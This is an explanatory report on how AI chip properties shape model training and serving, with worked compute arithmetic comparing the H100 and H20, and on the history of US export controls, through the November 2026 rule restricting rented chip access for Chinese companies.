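# How chips and export controls affect what AI models can do, how safe they are and how they can be misused

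## What does it take to train and run an AI model?

Export controls on AI chips forbid companies to sell certain processors abroad without a government licence. The United States has applied them broadly to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022, and has since tightened, extended and partly loosened them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips, data centres and training runs. Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and every answer it gives takes further arithmetic. The controls are meant to leave developers with fewer or slower chips, so that they can do less of both. Without some understanding of what the chips do, it is hard to judge whether the resulting models are much weaker, and whether weaker models are also less safe or less useful to criminals.

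### Training, inference and reasoning effort

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are fragments that average somewhat less than a word. The procedure calculates a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far.

Training sets a model's weights, which start as random numbers. The developer runs a batch of text through the model, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a useful model, whose weights are stored as a file. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can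 download, run and alter.

Inference means running the finished model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) shows that the two stages of inference load a chip quite differently. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model's weights.

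Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they give an answer. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this text a model may produce, without changing its weights. Raising it generally improves answers to hard problems but increases decode time, so the same model can perform well or badly depending on how much inference its operator can run.

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

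### Four properties of a chip

An AI chip is a processor built for AI models' calculations, which are mostly multiplications of very large tables of numbers. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Four of its properties matter here.

Arithmetic speed is the figure that headlines quote, and it is easy to misread. A chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so a speed means little without the bit length. Vendors also often quote speeds "with sparsity", meaning that the chip skips numbers that are zero in a regular pattern. Nvidia's H100 datasheet (2024) lists a rounded 16-bit speed of 2,000 trillion operations a second for the faster version of the chip, but the speed without sparsity is half that, according to a footnote. Another edition of the datasheet has the unrounded figure,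 1,979 trillion, so the speed without sparsity is about 989 trillion, which is the number to use for training.

Running a model also takes enough memory to hold its weights. The H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Patel and Singh list a model with 70 billion parameters at 140 GB when each parameter takes 16 bits, which already requires two H100s. The memory also has to hold the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them. For Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the cache takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens of conversation and 42.9 GB at 128,000.

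Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from that memory into the processor. On the H100 it is 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second. Bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, a divergence that engineers call the memory wall. In an older survey of hardware, Epoch AI found that bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years and arithmetic speed every 2.3.

The largest models don't fit in the memory of any single chip, so they must be split across several chips that exchange data. In a server with eight H100s, each chip can send and receive data at up to 900 GB a second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, compared with 128 GB a second over the standard connection inside a computer. Even NVLink runs at little more than a quarter of the speed at which an H100 reads its own memory, and connections between servers are slower still.

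Patel and Singh use a standard tool, the roofline model, to find which of these properties limits a given job. Let P be the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, B its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it fetches. The highest speed the chip can reach on that job is the smaller of P and B × I. The two are equal when I = P/B. Memory bandwidth limits jobs with a lower intensity than this, while peak speed limits those with a higher one. For the H100, P/B is 989 trillion divided by 3.35 trillion, or about 295 FLOP per byte.

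Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within the export rules. It is commonly reported to perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and to have a bandwidth of 4.0 TB a second, though these figures are less certain than the H100's, which come from Nvidia's datasheets. If they are right, the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed and about 120 per cent of its bandwidth, so its turning point is much lower, at 37 operations per byte.

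### A training run in numbers

A widely used rule puts the compute of a training run at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a plain origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the model, which makes 2 operations, and working out how to correct the weights costs about twice as much again, which makes 4 more.

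Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion of them for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, but memory must hold all the parameters.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about twice what Patel and Singh estimate by the same rule for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and nearly forty times their figure for OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3.

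A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish the job in about 35 days. No run reaches the chips' peak speed, because they spend time waiting for memory, for each other and for software, but a well-tuned run commonly reaches 40 per cent of it. At that rate, the cluster performs 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁸, operations a second. With 10,000 H20s, also at 40 per cent of their peak, the job would take about 235 days.

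Training on the H20 is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. A training step processes many tokens at once, so each number fetched from memory is used in many operations, and the H20's high memory bandwidth helps little. Finishing in 35 days would take about 67,000 H20s. That is possible in principle, but the speed of the links between chips would then matter too. Usually, groups of chips each process a different share of the text, then combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next step. More groups create more traffic for the same amount of useful work, and if the links are slow, fast chips sit idle while they wait for data.

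The owner of the H20s could wait 235 days for the run to finish, but a model that would have been competitive at the start would be much less so by the end. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it nearly triples in 235 days. The largest run in Epoch's estimates, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the cluster of 10,000 H100s four years.

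### Serving one user, and serving many

Suppose the finished model has 70 billion parameters and each takes one byte. The weights then take up 70 GB, which just fits on an H100. When one person is using the model, the chip must read all 70 GB from memory for every token it generates. An H100 reads 3.35 TB a second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second. The H20, which reads 4.0 TB a second, can generate at most 57.

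The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at training but about a fifth faster at generating text. Arithmetic speed hardly matters here, because the chip does only two operations for each byte it reads from memory, and both chips could do many more. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the minimum time for that reasoning is seven minutes on the H100 and just under six on the H20.

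Prefill, when the model processes the prompt, is more like training because its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can compute. A prompt of 10,000 tokens requires about 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 operations, which take the H100 1.4 seconds at peak speed and the H20 9.5 seconds. Users who give a model long documents and want short replies will notice the difference.

Commercial services process conversations in batches. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token of many conversations together. Tom's Hardware explains that batching gets the most tokens out of each chip. For each byte it reads, the chip performs two operations per conversation, so the intensity rises with the number of conversations. The H20's total output stops growing at about 18 simultaneous conversations, when it reaches roughly 1,060 tokens a second. The H100 overtakes it at about 22 and,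 if it has enough memory, keeps gaining until nearly 150, when it reaches about 7,000 tokens a second.

| Theoretical limits, from the figures above | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 989 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB a second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips, 40% used | 35 days | 235 days |
| Processing a 10,000-token prompt | 1.4 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
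| One conversation, tokens a second | 48 | 57 |
| Large batch of short conversations, total tokens a second | about 7,000 | about 1,060 |

Memory limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once. With 70 GB of weights on an 80 GB chip, 10 GB remain for the caches, which is enough for seven conversations of 4,000 tokens at 1.3 GB each. A single H100 therefore runs out of memory long before it reaches the limit of its computing power, so operators spread the model over several linked chips. Eight H100s have 640 GB between them, enough for the weights and over 400 such conversations. If the conversations grow to 128,000 tokens, as they may when a model works as an agent on a large body of code, the same eight chips can hold only thirteen. Batching also helps less with long conversations than with short ones, because users share the weights but each has a separate cache, and the chip has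 to read every cache again for every token. Patel and Singh conclude that bandwidth limits this part of the work whatever the size of the batch. The H100 is therefore far better than the H20 for many short exchanges, but the H20 regains much of its advantage when exchanges are long.

*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200, which has 192 GB of memory and about 8 TB a second of bandwidth. A single chip running 150 prompts through the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced about 4,100 tokens a second. The model's weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits, so a single conversation could get at most about 57 tokens a second. Batching the prompts produced about seventy times that. Splitting the model across eight B200s raised total throughput only 2.5 times. Splitting lets a larger model fit in memory and speeds up each answer, but the chips then spend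 much of their time exchanging partial results.

Software also affects how fast a chip runs a model. Zand and colleagues tested two servers with identical B300 chips. One took 2.1 times as long as the other to produce the first token from a small model because it ran a development build of the serving program. The B300 succeeds the B200 and has more memory, but it was 24 to 27 per cent slower than the B200 in their tests on the 70-billion-parameter model. These results come from single timed runs on new software, so the ranking may well change. A specification sheet gives a chip's upper limit, and two developers with the same chips can fall short of it by quite different amounts.

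### Counting chips

Chips differ so much that simply counting them is nearly useless. They are usually converted to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

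Converting chips to H100-equivalents by the ratio of their arithmetic speeds works well for training but can mislead badly for inference. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, although it serves a single user faster than an H100 does. A country's total in H100-equivalents reflects only arithmetic speed, one of the four chip properties.

*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) proposes a measure that also counts memory and the links between chips. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives some of the details. The index models a chip that serves agents, each with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. On that workload, a GB300 (Nvidia's B300 paired with a central processor) has eight times the capacity of an H200 (an H100 with larger and faster memory), though its lead in 8-bit arithmetic is much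 smaller. In a check on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of what the index had predicted. The direction of the result is therefore credible, but the factor of eight is only a rough estimate.

### Where the compute goes

The worked example covered only the final training run. Developers do a great deal of computing before that. They train many small models to find out which mixture of data and which settings work. This helps them avoid discovering a mistake on day 30 of a 35-day run, though some large runs still fail.

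Reinforcement learning follows the main training run. The model produces many attempts at tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or software repairs, and is then trained to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Producing the attempts is mostly ordinary decode, so this stage depends heavily on memory bandwidth, even though it is usually classed as training. Generating synthetic data, which is text that an existing model writes for the next one to train on, also depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The 235-day figure therefore understates how useful a stock of H20s is to a developer, because the H20s can take over this work and leave the faster chips free for the main run.

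Serving customers also takes chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers and running experiments for its next model. The shortage may first cause slow service, usage limits or a lower default reasoning effort, and later reduce the quality of that model.

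Most developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. The cloud companies also use their chips for their own research and for tasks such as ranking advertisements and search results. Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. Renting matters for export controls because it lets a company use chips in another country without buying them.

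### Growth and the current generation

The H100 is a convenient yardstick, but it is no longer Nvidia's leading chip. Nvidia's Blackwell generation followed it, first with the B200 and then with the B300, which has 288 GB of memory. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). The next generation, Vera Rubin, is already reaching customers, and Li's index puts it at about 2.2 times the GB300 for serving agents. Nvidia (2026) says Vera Rubin leads in a new set of serving tests.

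Nvidia has competitors, including some of its own customers. Google and Amazon design the TPU and Trainium chips for their data centres, and China's Huawei makes the Ascend series. OpenAI has designed an inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that it has 216 gibibytes of memory (about 232 GB) and a memory bandwidth of 15.4 TB a second, nearly double the B300's, and that volume production isn't due to ramp up until 2027. The design evidently reflects the constraint on decode calculated above.

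The computing power available for AI is growing because chips are getting better and more of them are being sold. Epoch AI finds that speed per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, and that compute per dollar doubles roughly every two and a half years. Total compute is growing faster. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the combined compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. The capacity to serve AI agents has grown faster still, by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for 8-bit compute, according to *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026).

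*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33 per cent to longer training runs and 27 per cent to better chips. On those figures, a developer who could buy plenty of older chips but not the newest ones would lose the smallest of the three sources of growth, while one who could buy neither would be much worse off.

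### Frontier and lower tier

A frontier model is one whose measured capability is at or near the best at a given date. An unchanged model can therefore stop being a frontier model as better ones appear. A single test no longer separates the best models once they score near 100 per cent, so researchers often combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, uses results from dozens of tests to place models on one scale, which lets Epoch AI compare models from different years.

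A lower-tier model is measurably behind the frontier at the same date, and it can end up there in two ways. A developer with fewer or weaker chips may train a smaller model, or train it on less text, so that it is weaker from the start. Alternatively, someone may cut down a strong model to run on cheaper hardware, by quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits), distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one), or lowering its reasoning effort. Researchers can compare a cut-down model with the original to see which abilities and restraints it kept. They have no such original for a model built on scarce chips, whose behaviour reflects what its developer chose to train and test. An experiment showing that compression damages a model's refusals therefore doesn't establish whether Chinese laboratories with H20s produce models that refuse less.

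Lower-tier hardware means chips well below the current data-centre generation in speed, memory or connections to other chips. It includes export versions such as the H20, most Chinese-made chips, and consumer graphics cards. The H100 is becoming lower-tier too. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and the H100 is now about that old. Developers can still train a good model on lower-tier chips if they have enough chips and time, and a few chips with ample memory can run a model that someone else trained on the best hardware.

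A model's capabilities are the tasks it can complete. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Misuse is the harmful use people actually make of a model. The useful measure of its danger is uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what they could do with the tools they already had.

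A model's capability, its safety and its potential for misuse can vary separately. A very capable model with strong safeguards may give a criminal less help than a mediocre open-weight model whose refusals somebody has removed. The mediocre model may be good enough for a crude fraud but useless for a task at the edge of expert knowledge, even with its refusals removed. Chips directly affect a model's capability and how many copies of it an operator can run. Their effect on safeguards is less direct, since it depends on how a developer uses limited compute and how shrinking a model affects it.

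## Which chips do the export controls restrict?

The US rules define a controlled chip by numerical limits, chiefly on its arithmetic speed, and exporters check a product's specifications against those limits to see whether they need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has changed the test repeatedly since October 2022, including twice after Nvidia designed chips that fell just outside the existing limits. In November 2026 it also restricted who may rent chips.

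### Total processing performance and performance density

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so 2 × M is the speed a datasheet lists. The calculation uses the speed without sparsity and, if a chip handles several bit lengths, the bit length that gives the highest TPP.

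Multiplying by the bit length stops vendors from changing a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by quoting its speed at a different bit length. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832, and the small difference is due to rounding. The H100's predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 4,992. The H20 is commonly reported to perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

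Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres and the H100's 814, so their densities are 6.0 and 19.4. The H20 reportedly uses a die as large as the H100's with much of it switched off, which gives it a density of 2.9.

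The thresholds for data-centre chips are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip is fully controlled if it has

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

Below that is what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "grey zone", where an exporter to China can notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether the sale may go ahead. It covers chips with

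- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H20 meets none of these tests because its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400 and its density is too low for the others. A chip with the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have had a density of at least 3.2 and fallen in the grey zone, so using a large die inefficiently had a regulatory advantage.

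The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting round the speed limit by using more, smaller chips. Suppose a designer divided the H100 into eight equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,979, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still need a licence. If the designer divided it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, too low for any of the tests to apply. But the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips, and the links between them would slow a large training run.

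### How the limits shaped Nvidia's products

The October 2022 rule required a licence for a chip only if its speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. The rule had no density test. The limit on links made sense because the largest models must be split across many chips. But Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing the links while keeping the full arithmetic speed. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links of 400 GB a second.

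| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed, GB a second | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

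BIS closed this gap in October 2023, explaining that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It dropped the test of link speed and added one for density. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) says the density test was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limits with many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose links are as fast as the H100's. Because neither TPP nor density measures memory, Nvidia could also give the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100, which is why it serves a single user so well. The 2023 test restricted training chips well but inference chips poorly.

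The 2023 rule also exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Exporters can ship faster gaming cards to China after the same 25-day notice. Consumer cards are therefore much easier to buy legally than data-centre chips of similar speed.

The controls depend on a chip's destination as well as its capabilities. BIS first required licences for China and Macau, then extended the requirement to more than forty countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It generally approves applications for most of the added countries, but generally refuses them for Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), which include China, Russia and Iran. A company based in one of those 22 countries, or with its ultimate parent there, also needs a licence for chips it buys through a subsidiary elsewhere.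 The foreign direct product rule extends US law to chips made in Taiwan by treating certain goods made abroad with American technology as if they were American exports.

BIS gave weapons and surveillance as its reasons for the controls. It argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design nuclear and other advanced weapons, and that China was seeking such models to surpass the United States militarily. Companies objected to the complexity of the rules, and a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese and other foreign suppliers would sell what American companies could not. BIS replied that it was keeping the controls as narrow as its security aims allowed. It also rejected calls for longer notice, saying that six months' warning in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

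### Memory, chip factories and model weights

By the end of 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security was also trying to hold back China's own chip industry. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), released on 2 December, for the first time controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a processor. The limit is 2 GB a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of memory, and all the HBM in production at the time exceeded it. HBM packaged with a processor follows the rules for that processor, so the H20 could still be sold with its memory, but a Chinese chip designer could not buy the same memory separately without a licence.

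The December package also extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to more machines made outside the United States. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that exporters need a special licence to supply, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic semiconductor industry. This aim was broader than keeping particular chips from China's armed forces. The memory limit's effect on Huawei depends on what Chinese factories can make themselves.

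Another way for a Chinese firm to get round the controls is to design a fast chip itself and order it from a foreign foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (16 January 2025) requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. A foundry can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the chip's designer.

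The AI Diffusion Rule, published a day earlier, would have required licences for advanced chips everywhere in the world. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could have received them under an exception. Many other countries would have had national caps, and arms-embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of refusal. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that any buyer outside the most restricted countries could still have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. American cloud companies could have applied for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

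The Diffusion Rule was also the first to control model weights. Someone who obtains a model's weights can use the model without needing the chips that trained it. The control covered closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). That is about eight times the compute of the 100-billion-parameter training run worked out earlier, and a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Exporting these weights to any destination would have required a licence, unless an exception applied. The control didn't cover open-weight models, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing the weights.

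Chip companies opposed the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called it poorly calibrated and disputed BIS's claim that it would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. The association argued that the quotas would apply to many mainstream products, whatever the size of the buyer's cluster. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The earlier country-based controls stayed in force.

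### From the H20 ban to the H200 licence

BIS can also restrict a chip without changing the published thresholds. Under the "is informed" procedure, it notifies a company that a particular product needs a licence. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it had received such a notice for the H20. The notice also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which was part of the 2023 test. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer.

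The US government reversed its policy in July and told Nvidia that it would grant licences to sell H20 chips in China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The cases for blocking and allowing the sales rest on opposite predictions about how quickly Chinese chipmakers can catch up. If Chinese developers would otherwise have to use much worse chips, selling them H20s gives them compute that they could not have had. But if they would soon have good domestic chips, refusing to sell gives Huawei the customers and income to improve its products.

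In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going to China and Macau with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review with a TPP of about 15,830, nearly seven times that of the H20. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and bandwidth of about 8,000 GB a second.

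BIS described the change as serving American leadership in AI, and most of the conditions protect American buyers. The applicant must show that sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take foundry capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what American customers have received of that product since its launch. If the supplier had delivered 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China could not qualify under this wording, because American customers would have received none.

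Other conditions concern how the chips are used after delivery. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and list certain remote users. If the buyer rents out computing power, its customers may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS permits it. BIS no longer has a general control on weights, but it can still restrict them through the licence for the chips.

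A laboratory in the United States, independent of everyone in the transaction, must also test a sample of chips from each shipment before export to confirm that they match the application. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go on to China. On 14 January 2026, separately from the BIS rule, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for those that American data centres will use. The tariff therefore applies to H200s that enter the country on their way to China. A charge on the export itself would have raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

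Under case-by-case review, an application may be approved, but approval is not guaranteed. The number of chips that reached China also depended on the country's own import limits and on Nvidia, which later halted shipments. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, although it could rent time on chips that someone else had bought.

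### The November 2026 rule on renting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access in mid-November 2026 (RIN 0694-AK50), which took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that data centres in third countries must not become a way round the existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

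Its central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Covered companies are those with their base or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS did not convert the limit into a number of chips, but an analysis in the National Law Review (2026) did. One H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 chips total 11,984,824 and one more exceeds the limit.

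For newer chips, the same article puts the limit at 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The B300 is faster than the B200 at 4 bits but not at 8 bits. TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest result, so a B300 takes up 50% more of the allowance than a B200, even if the customer never runs anything at 4 bits.

A cluster of 758 H100s is too small for frontier training. It would take about 15 months to complete the training run in the earlier example, which 10,000 H100s could finish in 35 days. It is large enough to train small models, adapt existing ones or serve many customers. The limit is also less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance, but that allowance applied to what one buyer received in a year, while the new limit applies to the computing power that all covered companies together can use at one data centre.

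Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily keep them under the limit, because BIS counts "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads as one, even if the only connection is digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It could use them for separate experiments or to serve customers, but combining them for one training run would mean linking the data centres, which could bring the total over the limit.

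The seller's obligations extend beyond its own customer. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller who wants to show that it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. WilmerHale points out that a data centre can also exceed the limit indirectly, by serving an otherwise permitted customer who uses the chips to train or provide models for a Chinese company.

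The rule also applies after the chips are installed. Suppose a data-centre owner in Malaysia bought 400 B200s to serve local banks and later wants to rent them all to a Chinese developer. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer of the chips, so the owner needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them or a foreign company built the American chips into its own servers. No licence exceptions apply, but BIS reviews applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

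A "commercial recommender system" is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must exist exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as on shopping and social media sites. A system designed or used to generate new content does not qualify. The exemption lets Chinese retailers and video platforms keep an ordinary commercial service abroad, but the same chips can also run a language model, so its reliability depends on checks of how the customer uses them.

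Operators who already provide "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Otherwise, they may face future export restrictions. Companies can send comments on the rule until 19 January.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on to prohibited users. Recipients based in the United States or with an ultimate parent there are exempt, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026), but the supplier must report to BIS each month who received which chips and how many. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this provision, but it is not exempt from the limit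 on renting to Chinese companies. Under the rule text quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Commerce may also respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations where countries tolerate evasion.

At the same time, BIS tightened the foundry rule for chips whose designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in one of the restricted country groups or the five added countries. It removed two of the ways a foundry or packaging company could overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is controlled. In most of these cases, BIS must now have approved or authorised the designer.

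Finally, the rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its allowance of 26.9 million TPP and its control on exports of closed model weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, and much of the new system depends on that reach.

### Was renting already unlawful?

BIS says some of this renting was already illegal. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence to send advanced chips abroad when they are "for an entity" based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS now reads this to include chips for a data centre where such an entity is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the total compute. On this reading, companies that broke the requirement should report themselves. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that rented 60,000 to a Chinese developer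 would have needed a licence even before November. If it had rented out 40,000, it would not have needed one under the older requirement, but it would now be more than fifty times over the new limit.

Several law firms dispute this. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley concludes that US controls did not bar data centres from providing such remote access before the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the earlier law contestable.

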